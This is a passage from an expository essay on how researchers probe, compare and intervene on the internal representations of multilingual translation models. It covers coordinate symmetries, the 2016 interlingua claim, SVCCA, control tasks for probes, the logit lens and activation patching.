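The same paper has a more hopeful theorem, which makes the stronger assumption that each pair of sentences starts as a meaning, a vector *z* drawn from one common distribution, and that every language has a fixed, reversible rule for turning *z* into a sentence. The English sentences in every collection then have the same distribution, so *d* is 0 and the floor disappears.

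Languages can be drawn as points, with a line between any two that have translated text. If the lines connect all the points, and there is enough text for each line, the error between any two languages is at most 2ρ² times the sum of the errors along the path between them. Here the error is a squared distance between vectors, and ρ limits how much an encoder or decoder can magnify a small difference in its input. Ten languages can be connected with 9 of the 45 possible pairs, but the choice of pairs affects the bound. With ρ = 1 and an error of 0.01 on each line, pairing nine languages with English gives a bound of 0.04 between any two of the nine, while a chain of all ten gives 0.18 between the languages at its ends.

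This works in theory partly because each language's decoder is the inverse of its encoder. In Lu and colleagues' system, only the added task of reproducing English sentences tied the English encoder to the English decoder.

A reversible rule is too simple for real languages, since it cannot be run backwards from the English *you* to determine whether the French is *tu* or *vous*. Zhao and colleagues prove a second version that allows several wordings for one meaning, but it still assumes that the meanings come from the same distribution for every language pair. This assumption is false when the Nepali text is mostly product reviews.

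### No fixed codebook

Even with all these assumptions, training cannot recover the true encoders. If a reversible scrambling step is added to the end of every encoder and the matching unscrambling step to the start of every decoder, every translation stays the same. The same can be done between two layers of one network without changing its output.

Suppose that a network's hidden state is (3, 1) for one sentence and (1, 3) for another, and that the next layer computes twice the first number plus the second, giving 7 and 5. If we replace the two numbers with their sum and difference, the states become (4, 2) and (4, −2). The next layer can still produce 7 and 5 by computing 1.5 times the first number plus 0.5 times the second. Someone looking only at the first number could tell the sentences apart in the original network but not in the altered one, even though both networks give the same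 outputs.

In general, if one layer multiplies its input *x* by weights W₁ and the next multiplies the result by W₂, then for any invertible matrix T

W₂W₁*x* = (W₂T⁻¹)(TW₁)*x*

The hidden state changes from W₁*x* to TW₁*x*, but the output stays the same. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) follows such a network along a continuous path of weights on which the hidden representations keep changing while the output stays fixed. Along this path, the information a linear probe can read from the states can change, and so can how similar two states appear.

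A real network has nonlinear steps between its layers, and these allow fewer changes. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). If the network instead stores the sum and difference of 3 and −1, which are 2 and 4, ReLU leaves both unchanged, and converting back gives (3, −1) rather than (3, 0).

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the permitted changes by the part of the transformer they apply to. The main hidden state, to which each layer adds its result, needs special care because the network normalises it before each layer uses it. One normalisation method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the state's numbers and divides by their spread, while another, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction. Both usually then multiply each number by its own learned factor, called the gain. *Signed-Permutation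 Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) works out which changes to the hidden state are still permitted given these steps.

| Part of the transformer | Changes of coordinates that leave every output the same |
|---|---|
| Queries and keys of one attention head | Any invertible linear map of the queries, undone in the keys |
| Values of one attention head | Any invertible linear map, undone in the output weights |
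| Heads within a layer | Reordering |
| Units inside a feed-forward layer | Reordering; with ReLU, also multiplying a unit by a positive number |
| Main hidden state, with LayerNorm | Reordering, and flipping all the signs together |
| Main hidden state, with RMSNorm | Reordering, and flipping any of the signs |
| Main hidden state, after moving the gains into neighbouring weights | Any rotation or reflection (LayerNorm first has to be rewritten as RMSNorm) |

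A rotation would mix numbers that have different gains, so the gains must be removed first. Position information can also limit which rotations are possible. Many language models mark a word's position by rotating pairs of numbers in the queries and keys, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that the only rotations of queries and keys compatible with this are separate ones within each pair.

Sweeney tried permitted relabellings on seven models, including the encoder-decoder model T5-small and language models with up to eight billion parameters. The output scores changed by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. GPT-2 does not permit independent sign flips because it uses LayerNorm, and flipping signs this way changed its output scores by 105.8.

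### What an auditor can carry over to another model

Suppose an auditor finds that number 17 of a hidden state is high whenever the subject is plural. This may not apply to another model, even one with exactly the same outputs, because that model may encode the same information in number 203 with the sign reversed. If the auditor tried to make a verb plural in the second model, raising number 17 would change something else, and raising number 203 would push the verb toward the singular.

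The sign alone can matter a great deal. Sweeney took a small set of learned weight changes that made the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B classify the sentiment of sentences with an accuracy of 0.945, and moved it to a relabelled copy of the model. Accuracy was 0.944 with the correct order and signs, but 0.523 with the correct order and no sign changes, which is no better than the model without the added weights.

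Nobody relabels a production model this way, but ordinary training can also rearrange positions. Sweeney found that models fine-tuned from the same base kept between 96.2% and 100% of their positions. Between models from separate training runs, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, only 0.5% to 3.1% of positions had a match that held across prompts. An interpretation of individual positions therefore has a fair chance of remaining valid after fine-tuning, but very little chance after retraining from scratch.

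Probes run into the same problem, but an auditor can do more about it. If a probe reads the first number in the original two-number network, the equivalent probe in the altered network reads half the sum of both numbers. Both probes are linear, and a linear probe that works in one set of coordinates always has a linear counterpart in the other, although a probe restricted to a few numbers may not have a counterpart that meets the same restriction. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, point out that such a restriction can make a property look absent from a model when it is only spread over more numbers.

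Lee and Kondor also tested whether probes transfer between real models. They trained probes on Qwen-2.5-7B, matched its hidden states to those of Mistral-7B on unlabeled texts, and used the match to apply the probes to Mistral. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the sentiment probe scored 0.975 in Qwen and 0.972 in Mistral. The probe for jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, fell from 0.974 to 0.669. How well the sentiment probe transferred did not predict how well the jailbreak probe would, and Lee and Kondor do not consider the transferred probes ready for use without further checks.

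### When separately trained models agree

Probes could transfer between models only because the two sets of hidden states had something in common. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves an exact theorem about this for the last layer. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final hidden state and a vector for that token. If two models give the same probability to every token in every context, and their states and token vectors vary enough to span all the available dimensions, a single invertible linear map turns the final states of one model into those of the other.

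Trained models never produce exactly the same probabilities, and nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee similar hidden states. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) constructed pairs of models whose probabilities are arbitrarily close, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, but whose hidden states no linear map can closely match. The two models arrange the clusters of states for different tokens differently, so that neighbours in one are far apart in the other. Lengthening the token vectors makes both models almost certain of the same token each time, which shrinks the difference in probabilities toward zero without changing the hidden states.

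Nielsen and colleagues found image classifiers that performed about equally well but had clearly dissimilar representations, apparently for the same reason. They also defined a stricter distance between models, based on the logarithms of the probabilities. Models that are close by this measure are guaranteed to have similar representations. In tests on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations.

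For translation, the last layer is the wrong place to look. An interlingua would be at the encoder's output, with the whole decoder between it and the probabilities. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, have a result for such middle layers. Given perfect training on unlimited data, and outputs that agree, the middle layers of two training runs match after a rotation, reflection or shift, with a remaining mismatch of at most

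c √(2L + L²) Δ

where c and Δ do not depend on the model and L limits how much the later layers stretch or shrink distances. With L = 0 the match is exact. With L = 0.01 the square root is already 0.14, and with L = 0.1 it is 0.46, so the guarantee weakens quickly. Nelson and colleagues admit that L is hard to test. They also separate agreement between training runs from agreement with whatever really produced the data. Two translation systems could have matching hidden states that correspond to no category a linguist would recognise.

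Training itself may also pick out one of the many equivalent codes. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, large models come to represent the world in much the same way, even with different designs and different data. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) proves an extreme form of this hypothesis for networks with only linear layers. Almost all of the best solutions for such networks have representations that do not match from one network to another, but the noise in ordinary training favours the solutions whose representations do match.

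A network with two weights shows the mechanism. It multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and the correct product is 4. The choices *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *a* = 2, *b* = 2 give the same output but different hidden states. Training on small random batches acts like an extra penalty on large gradients, which here grows with *a*² + *b*². The penalty is 17 for the first choice and 8 for the second, so training drifts toward the second wherever it starts. In larger linear networks, the same penalty leaves only the rotation and scaling of the hidden states undetermined.

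Ziyin and Chuang list at least six conditions under which this result fails. One is a prediction error that depends on the input, which any real translation system has. They describe the measured alignment between real models as rather weak so far. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers also disagree about what the models are supposed to be converging on, and better models have more similar representations by only one measure of similarity.

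### From a theorem to a particular network

Theorems of this kind can rule out an inference for every network. They show, for example, that identical translations do not establish identical hidden states. The theorems are much less useful for making numerical estimates about one trained system. Calculating the error floor for Google's network would require *d*, the distance between two collections of sentences. Counting sentences gives no usable estimate of *d*, because most sentences occur only once in any collection.

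They would also need an upper limit on ε, and a classifier can give only a lower one. If it guesses the source language correctly 70% of the time, ε is at least 0.4, but a better classifier might raise that figure. If a classifier fails, ε could still be large, because the classifier may be a poor one.

Hidden states can still be decoded without a fixed codebook, because a reversible change of coordinates destroys no information. Anyone with enough altered states from the two-number network, and the sentences they came from, could fit a new linear probe to recover what the first number used to hold. They would have to fit another probe for each new network.

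## Measurements of internal representations: what they contain and how far languages share them

No fixed codebook lists what hidden states mean, but researchers can record thousands of them and compare them. Based on such a comparison, Google announced in November 2016 that its translation system might have formed an interlingua by itself.

### The interlingua claim

Johnson and colleagues asked whether their shared network represents sentences with the same meaning similarly across languages. They used a model trained to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean, and found 74 English sentences that had both a Japanese and a Korean translation. The model translated each version into the other two languages, producing 444 translations. At each of the 9,978 decoding steps, the researchers recorded the context vector, the weighted sum of encoder states that attention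 passes to the decoder.

They then used t-SNE to plot these vectors as points in three dimensions, with one colour for each of the 74 sentences. The points formed well-defined clusters, each of a single colour. One cluster contained only translations of "The stratosphere extends from about 10km to about 50km in altitude" and included all three source languages.

Schuster, Johnson and Thorat (2016) presented the plot to the public in *Zero-Shot Translation with Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*. They wrote that the network "must be encoding something about the semantics of the sentence" and called this "a sign of existence of an interlingua". In the abstract of the paper they published the next year, Johnson and colleagues claimed only that their analyses hint at one.

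The press was less careful. TechCrunch asked whether the computer had developed its own internal language and answered that Google's researchers "think that it has". Slashdot, a forum for programmers, carried that report as *Google's AI Translation Tool Creates Its Own Secret Language*. In February, the World Economic Forum published *Google's AI translation tool seems to have invented its own language* (2017). Fewster, on the programming site freeCodeCamp, added that "nobody told it to". Davies (2016), in *Google AI translation tool starts to teach itself*, assured readers that the system had not invented a language "to hide evil intentions from its human masters".

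Some Slashdot readers were unimpressed, and one pointed out that the purpose of neural networks is to learn internal representations. The researchers had every number in the vectors, so nothing was secret, but they had no way to interpret them. The vectors formed during training without being explicitly specified, as do the hidden states of every trained network.

### What the plot could show

t-SNE keeps neighbours together and sacrifices most other distances. For each point, it converts the distance *d* to every other point into a weight proportional to

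e^(−*d*² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how far the neighbourhood reaches. It then moves the points around in the drawing until the neighbours there match these weights as well as possible. With σ = 2, a point at distance 2 gets a weight of 0.61, while points at distances 20 and 200 both get practically zero. Two pairs of clusters can therefore look equally far apart in the drawing when one gap is really ten times the other. The size of a cluster is a poor guide to its real spread, because the method picks σ separately for each point. With a small neighbourhood, even random points can gather into clumps.

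So the plot is good evidence that the vectors for one sentence are mostly closer to each other than to the vectors for 73 sentences about other things. Japanese and Korean vectors within a cluster could still differ in some consistent way. Part of the closeness may also come from matching text, such as the figures 10 and 50, which probably appear in all three versions of the stratosphere sentence.

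Johnson and colleagues also printed a plot that Google left out of its announcement. It shows translations by a model trained only on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish. They had the model translate 153 sentences in these two directions and directly from Portuguese to Spanish, a zero-shot translation. Many of the zero-shot translations formed a large region of their own, away from the translations of the same sentences in the trained directions. Zero-shot translations in that region tended to have lower BLEU scores.

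To check this without relying on the drawing, the researchers treated each translation's vectors as a path and measured the average distance between two paths. The farther a zero-shot translation lay from a trained one, the lower its BLEU score tended to be. The correlation was −0.42, so distance accounts for about 18% of the variation in scores. The model's representation was partly shared between languages, and in many cases the model could translate without a shared representation, though less well.

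### Comparing hidden states by calculation

Measuring distances in the original space avoids the distortions of a drawing, but the choice of measure can still decide the answer. Suppose a network has these two-number hidden states for two English words and their French translations:

| Word | Hidden state | After subtracting the language's mean |
|---|---|---|
| *cat* | (10, 1) | (0, 1) |
| *tax* | (10, −1) | (0, −1) |
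| *chat* (cat) | (−10, 1) | (0, 1) |
| *taxe* (tax) | (−10, −1) | (0, −1) |

In the original states, *cat* is 2 units from *tax* and 20 from *chat*, so its nearest neighbour is *tax*. Cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors, gives the same result. It multiplies the vectors position by position, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. For *cat* and *tax* this is (100 − 1) / 101 = 0.98, and for *cat* and *chat* it is (−100 + 1) / 101 = −0.98, close to the minimum of −1. The network therefore appears to group words by language, regardless of meaning.

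The mean of the English states is (10, 0) and the mean of the French states is (−10, 0). Subtracting each language's mean makes *cat* and *chat* identical and leaves *tax* pointing the opposite way. The second number already contained the meaning, but the much larger first number, which marks the language, obscured it. A later layer that uses only the second number would treat both languages alike without any subtraction, but a layer that adds the two numbers would not. The source language is also completely recoverable from these states, so the impossibility theorem sets no minimum for this network's errors.

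Whole sentences are harder to compare. A sentence and its translation usually have different numbers of tokens, and the two languages may use different coordinates. Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, dealt with both problems through singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA):

1. They ran nearly 3,000 sentences, each available in every language, through the network and averaged each sentence's hidden states at one layer. This gave every language a table with one row per sentence.
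2. They reduced each table to the directions in which its rows vary most, keeping 99% of the variance.
3. For two languages, they looked for weighted sums of the columns in one table that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums in the other.
4. They averaged these correlations into one score, with 1 as the highest.

In the four-word example, the first number does not vary within a language, so step 2 removes it. The second numbers match perfectly, which gives a score of 1. (A real measurement would need far more than two words per language, because any two pairs of differing numbers correlate perfectly.) But SVCCA would also give a score of 1 if the French signs were swapped, with *chat* at (−10, −1) and *taxe* at (−10, 1). The nearest neighbour of *cat*, after subtracting the means, would be *taxe*. A high score shows that two languages carry much the same information, possibly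 in different codes, so a decoder that relies on the English code could still decode the French incorrectly.

### Traces of the source language

Kudugunta and colleagues applied SVCCA to a Google network for 103 languages, trained on more than 25 billion sentence pairs with English on one side. The languages grouped roughly by family, with Slavic, Germanic, Romance and other clusters. Within Slavic, the groups followed the branches of linguists' family tree. Serbian and Croatian, which many linguists consider one language, were nearest neighbours even in the embedding layer, although the Serbian text was in Cyrillic and the Croatian in Roman letters, so they had no pieces of words in common. The alphabet visibly influenced the representations at the bottom of the encoder, but its influence weakened in higher layers as that of language family grew.

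Johnson and colleagues had found something similar when they gave one of their networks a blend of two target-language tags. As they shifted the blend from Russian to Belarusian, the output changed from Russian to Ukrainian and then to Belarusian.

When the target was English, the representations of different source languages became more similar from layer to layer, as they would on the way to an interlingua, but Kudugunta and colleagues found them "far from perfectly aligned" even at the top of the encoder. When English was the source, the representations of the same sentences moved apart in the higher layers depending on the target language, because the encoder also receives the target tag. In DLT, by contrast, the Esperanto did not depend on the receiver's language.

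These plots cannot separate the possible causes of clustering. Related languages often share a script, and Kudugunta and colleagues add that languages with the same script may belong to the same political bloc, which affects what text is on the web. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) notes that such studies had not quantified the clustering for each language.

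*Inspection of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Mullov, 2017), a bachelor's thesis from Karlsruhe, used a classifier to test whether context vectors contain information about the source language. The translation systems had five source and five target languages, giving 25 combinations. A one-layer classifier identified the right combination from a single context vector up to 95.75% of the time. The vectors clearly carry information about the source language as well as the target, which the network has to produce. A classifier that always identified the target correctly but guessed the source at random would be right only 20% of the time.

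The trace was simple enough that adding one vector could usually switch it from language A to language B. When Mullov added this vector to the context vector of a sentence in A, the classifier identified the sentence as B in 90.9% of cases. The same vector worked for every target language. In the four-word example, the vector would be (−20, 0), which turns the state for *cat* into the state for *chat*. The experiment changed only the classifier's input, so it does not show that the translation system would also have treated the sentence as one in B.

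### Concepts and languages in NLLB-200

Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, tested the same idea on a much larger set of languages. NLLB-200 is Meta's translation model for 200 languages, and Mathewson used a small version of it with 600 million parameters. The test words were 101 basic concepts such as *water*, *dog* and *night*, from a list that linguists use to compare languages, in 135 languages. Mathewson split each of the 13,635 encoder states into four parts:

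state = overall mean + concept + language + remainder

For words given on their own, the concept part, which is the same in every language, accounted for 44.7% of the variation. The language part, which is the same for every concept, accounted for 25.7%, and the remaining 29.6% was specific to one word in one language.

Mathewson also divided the average distance between concepts by the average distance between translations of the same concept. With cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity), this ratio is 1.01 for the four-word example (2 divided by 1.98). After subtracting the language means, it is infinite because the translations coincide. For NLLB-200, the subtraction raised the ratio from 1.15 to 2.46. The ratio reached 2.60 for languages in different scripts, so shared spelling cannot explain the increase. NLLB-200 thus resembles the four-word network, but its translations of a word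 still differ clearly after the subtraction.

Agreement also varied widely between concepts. Mathewson put each foreign word into the English frame "I saw a … near the river" and measured how similar the internal states for each concept were across languages, where 1 means they point in the same direction. *Night* scored highest at 0.91 and *louse* lowest at 0.12. Words for people averaged 0.77, and pronouns and words like *this* averaged 0.45. The English frame raises all these figures because it gives every word the same surrounding words, but the ranking was similar when the words were tested alone. One would expect a common representation to fail for pronouns, because languages differ in how they treat politeness, gender and whether *we* includes the listener. French *tu* is informal, for example, while English *you* can be formal or informal.

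With the same frame, the average similarity across a sample of 39 languages rose from 0.35 in the first of the twelve encoder layers to 0.86 in the eleventh, then fell to 0.80 in the last. The fall came mainly from pronouns and verbs, while nouns such as *rain* and *dog* kept becoming more similar through the last layer.

On the companion site *Probing Conceptual Universals in a 200-Language Neural Translator*, Mathewson had also predicted that languages with similar pronunciation would be close together in the model, with a correlation above 0.3 across all languages. The correlation was 0.24 for isolated words and 0.13 in the English frame. Within subfamilies of closely related languages, it was 0.65.

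Single words for basic things are an easy test for an interlingua. Translating a sentence also requires tracking who did what to whom, which none of these figures measure.

### Probes and what they may learn for themselves

A similarity score does not reveal what two sentences have in common. Probes can test for one property at a time. For tense, researchers run sentences with labelled verbs through the finished network, record the hidden state at each verb, and leave the network's weights alone. The simplest probe computes a score

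*w* · *h* + *b*

from a hidden state *h* and answers "past" if the score is positive. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*, and the researchers then count correct answers on new sentences. In the four-word network, *w* = (0, 1) and *b* = 0 separate cats from taxes in both languages, and *w* = (1, 0) separates English from French.

*What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to recurrent translation networks, using their internal states to predict each word's part of speech and grammatical features such as gender and number. Lower encoder layers gave better predictions than higher ones, even though deeper networks translated better. Networks that built words from their letters gave better predictions than networks with one vector per word, especially for rare words. The decoder's states contained much less of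 this information than the encoder's.

The same researchers went on to study syntax and meaning in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2020). They found that word meaning and relations between distant words were easier to recover from higher layers. This order resembles that of a hand-written system, which analyzes word forms before sentence structure, but it arose from training on sentence pairs alone.

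Such results are hard to interpret because the probe is also trained and may learn the task itself. Labelling each English word with its most common part of speech is correct about nine times out of ten, so a flexible probe can score well by identifying the word from its hidden state and memorising that word's label. The grammatical information then comes from the probe's training data rather than from the hidden states.

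Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A control task gives every word a random label, so that *cat* is always a 17, say, and *run* is always a 4. These labels have nothing to do with language, and a probe can get them right only by memorising them. The useful figure is the difference:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

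Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large probe gets 97% of parts of speech right and 92% of the random labels, while a linear probe gets 96% and 71%. The large probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 25 for the linear probe, so the linear probe's score is much better evidence about the hidden states.

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a recurrent language model, and found that commonly used probes were not selective. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate at parts of speech, but probes on the second were substantially more selective. This complicates the translation results, because a lower layer may score higher on word forms partly because the word itself is easier to identify there. A control task covers only this shortcut, so a selective probe for tense could still be relying on traces that words like *yesterday* left in the verb's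 hidden state.

### Applying the output layer early

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training, so it cannot learn the task itself. A language model normally multiplies only its final hidden state by each token's output vector to get that token's score, or logit. Earlier hidden states have the same length, so a researcher can also pass them through the output layer and see which token scores highest.

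Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model is translating the French *fleur* into Chinese. The first number in its hidden state represents the idea of a flower, the second is positive for English and negative for Chinese, and the third holds other information, such as the language requested. The output vector for *flower* is (2, 1, 0), and the one for 花 is (1, −2, 0). Halfway through the model, the state is (3, 0, 10), which gives *flower* a score of 6 and 花 a score of 3. Considering only these two words, *flower* has a probability of 95% and 花 has 5%. The last layers change the state to (3, −3, 0), which changes the scores to 3 and 9, and the probability of 花 rises to 99.8%.

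*Flower* scored higher than the Chinese word in the middle state because its output vector lies closer to the idea of a flower. This makes it look as if the model first arrived at the English word and then translated it, but the state had a zero for language. The largest number in the state, the 10, had no effect on either score.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, saw this sequence in Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. Their prompts listed four words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth word without one. They chose Chinese words that are a single token in Llama-2's vocabulary and have a single-token English translation, so that they could read off both probabilities at every layer. The largest model, with 80 layers, went through three phases:

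| Layers | Next-token probabilities | Language on top |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Spread almost evenly over 32,000 tokens | None |
| 41–70 | Concentrated on a few tokens | English |
| 71–80 | Concentrated on a few tokens | Chinese |

English also came first when the model filled a gap in a Chinese sentence, which involved no translation. When it had to repeat a Chinese word, Chinese and English rose together. For German, French and Russian, English usually still came first in the repetition task, though less clearly. Wendler and colleagues suspect this is partly because many words in those languages take several tokens.

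### English, or concepts closer to English

Wendler and colleagues concluded that Llama-2's middle layers work with concepts rather than translating into English, and that English words lie closest to these concepts because the model saw so much English. They also measured how much of each hidden state points in directions that affect the token scores. On their scale, this was about 20% until layer 70 and rose to 30% as Chinese replaced English. A state that simply stood for an English word would have scored higher in the middle layers.

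*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) gives English a larger role. The researchers applied the logit lens to sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin instead of single words from a list. For words that carry much of the meaning, the hidden states were first close to English and only later to the word in the target language. The researchers argue that models make key decisions in a space closest to English, whatever the input and output languages, and that users have no way of noticing this. Their experiments altering hidden states also support the claim and are stronger evidence than the lens alone.

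Both groups agree that English words score highest in the middle layers, but they differ over how much of the computation depends on English. This matters for translation because a model that passed through the English word *you* would lose the difference between *tu* and *vous*, as pivot translation does. A model that passes through a concept close to *you* can keep that distinction in parts of its state that do not affect the token scores. The logit lens would show *you* in both cases.

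Models trained on other data show that English has no special status. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) compared Llama with two models trained on more Japanese. Swallow, a Llama model trained further on Japanese, gave Japanese words noticeable probability in the middle layers. In LLM-jp, trained on English and Japanese, English was nearly absent in those layers when the model repeated or completed Japanese text. Both views can explain these results. A model trained on a lot of Japanese could use Japanese words as its pivot, or its concepts could lie closer to Japanese.

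Comparing only English and the target language can also miss a third language in the model's internal representations. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) therefore summed the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages at every layer, ignoring values below 0.1 to avoid false matches.

*Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) examined reasoning that models write out in words. On school mathematics problems in 11 languages, two Qwen models from China did about as well reasoning in Chinese as in English, or better, and one LLM-jp model did best in Japanese. The paper attributes this to how often the languages appeared in training. Additional training does not always change which language works best. A Qwen model adapted to Japanese solved 80.0% of the problems when reasoning in English and 46.5% when reasoning in Japanese. These results concern visible text, and the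 hidden states behind Chinese reasoning could still be closer to English words, or not close to any words.

As of September 2026, the reliability of the logit lens was in question, as the title of *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) indicates. A related tool, the tuned lens, trains a small conversion for each layer so that intermediate states predict the model's final output. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because the conversion would learn to turn an English-like state into the Chinese answer, erasing the effect they were looking for. The plain logit lens can make a state look more English than it is, because it can describe the state only in terms of existing words. A concept that belongs to no language still comes out as the nearest token, which will usually be English in a model trained mostly on English. Only a small share of the state affects token scores, which favours the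 view of Wendler and colleagues, but the lens cannot settle the question.

### What correlation cannot show

A network can also carry information that it never uses. Suppose a hidden state is (3, 1) for a verb in the past tense and (3, −1) for one in the present. A probe that reads the second number will always identify the tense correctly and will pass a control task. But if the next layer only doubles the first number, it computes 6 in both cases, and the tense has no effect on the translation. The probe would score just as well on a network that does use the second number.

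The same doubt applies to the language offset in NLLB-200, which the decoder may need or ignore. It also applies to the English words in Llama-2's middle layers, which could be a step toward the Chinese word or a by-product of where the output vectors lie.

Even if a probe finds the *not* of "Do not take with alcohol" in the encoder's hidden states, the decoder can still leave it out, and neural systems do drop words. To find out whether the decoder depends on that part of the state, an auditor has to change it and see whether the translation changes too.

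## Intervention experiments: which internal states determine the translation

In an intervention experiment, a researcher changes some of a network's numbers partway through a translation and lets the remaining layers finish.

### Changing single numbers

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, intervened on the encoder states of recurrent networks that translated from English into five languages. Each state had 500 numbers, which they call neurons. They trained three networks for each language and ranked each neuron by how closely its values followed those of a neuron in another network, assuming that several networks would independently learn whatever matters most. Setting the top 50 neurons of an English-Spanish network to zero lowered its BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it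 by only 2 or 3.

To control tense, the researchers found the neuron that best predicted the tense of the translated verb and overwrote its value at the English verb. The network normally translated "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" with the Spanish past tense *apoyó*. Setting a tense neuron to −3 changed the verb to the imperfect *apoyaba*, and setting it to 0 changed the verb to the present *apoya*. The researchers counted a change as successful if the translated word matching the English one had the intended form.

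| Change attempted, English to Spanish | Neurons overwritten | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Singular or plural | 5 | 37% |
| Masculine or feminine | 5 | 21% |

For tense, this confirms that the decoder uses the kind of grammatical information that probes had found in such encoders. The evidence for gender is much weaker, even though Bau and colleagues picked the five neurons that best predicted gender. They suspect that more neurons encode gender than tense.

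Large changes also broke the translation. Setting one neuron to 0.125 turned "Las partes interesadas" (the interested parties) into the correct singular "La parte interesada". Setting it to 0.5 produced "Gran útil" (roughly "great useful"). This is singular, as intended, but the decoder was working from a state unlike any that occurred in training, so its output is little evidence of how it ordinarily translates.

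### Copying a state from one run into another

Activation patching avoids made-up values by replacing a hidden state in one run with that from another run. Suppose a language model translates *book* into French in run A, giving *livre*, and *lemon* into German in run B, giving *Zitrone*. A researcher saves the state at the end of A's prompt at some layer, overwrites B's state at the same layer and position, and lets B finish. The experiment is then repeated at every other layer. Each possible output has a different meaning:

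| Output of run B | What the copied state changed | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| *Zitrone* | Nothing | The state does not yet determine the answer, or later layers overwrite it |
| *citron* | The language | The model can change the language and keep the concept |
| *Buch* | The concept | The model can change the concept and keep the language |
| *livre* | Both | Concept and language may be separate or fused |
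| Anything else | Unclear | The patch may have broken the computation |

The result can depend on the layer. Suppose, for example, that a state consists of two numbers. The first is 3 for a book and −3 for a lemon, and the second is 1 for French and −1 for German. Each number is 0 until the model has computed it.

| Layer of the patch | State in A | State in B | B's final state after the patch | Output |
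|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−3, −1) | *Zitrone* |
| 15 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (−3, 1) | *citron* |
| 25 | (3, 1) | (−3, −1) | (3, 1) | *livre* |

The patch at layer 15 transfers the output language, French, but no concept. B's later layers can still attend to *lemon* in B's prompt, so they fill in −3 for the concept and the model outputs the French word for lemon.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, found that the output language appears in earlier layers than the concept at the end of the prompt in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0. In run A the model translated a word such as *book* from German into Italian, and in run B it translated a word such as *lemon* from French into Chinese. Each prompt began with five examples. They copied the model's internal state at the end of the prompt from run A into run B, and averaged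 the results over 200 pairs of prompts. When they did this at layers up to 11, the model still wrote the Chinese word for lemon. From layer 12 to about layer 16 it tended to write *limone*, the Italian for lemon, and after that *libro*, the Italian for book.

The Chinese word for book did not appear in this experiment. By the time the copied state contained the concept, it also contained the output language, Italian. To transfer the concept without the language, Dumas and colleagues patched a different position, the last token of the word to be translated.

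They used the last token because a word may consist of several tokens, and the model combines them at the last one. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, showed this in the same model with English words that they split artificially, such as *po* + *or* and *err* + *or*. They copied the output of a single early attention layer at the second piece from one word's run into the other's. Across about 6,400 such pairs, this patch moved the resulting state 53% of the way toward the other word.

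Dumas and colleagues replaced the state at the last token of the French word, starting at one layer and continuing through all later ones. When the starting layer was 15 or earlier, run B assigned high probability to the Chinese word for book, so the replacement had changed the concept but not the language.

### Separate storage or separate arrival

The remaining alternative was that the copied state held a specifically German concept of a book, which the model translated into Chinese using a mechanism specific to that language pair. To rule this out, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept across several languages.

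Suppose again that 3 stands for a book and −3 for a lemon, but that Spanish may or may not use the same code as German:

| | *Book* in German | *Book* in Spanish | Average for *book* | Average for *lemon* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared code | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Separate codes | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The average still identifies the concept if the code is shared, but if the codes are separate, the averages for book and lemon are the same and give the model no information about which concept to translate.

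The researchers averaged the model's internal states over source prompts with five input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and five output languages, then patched the average into the French-to-Chinese run. This made the correct Chinese word more likely than a patch from a single run did. Averaging over different example words within one pair of languages did not produce this gain. The experiment gave similar results in six other models with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

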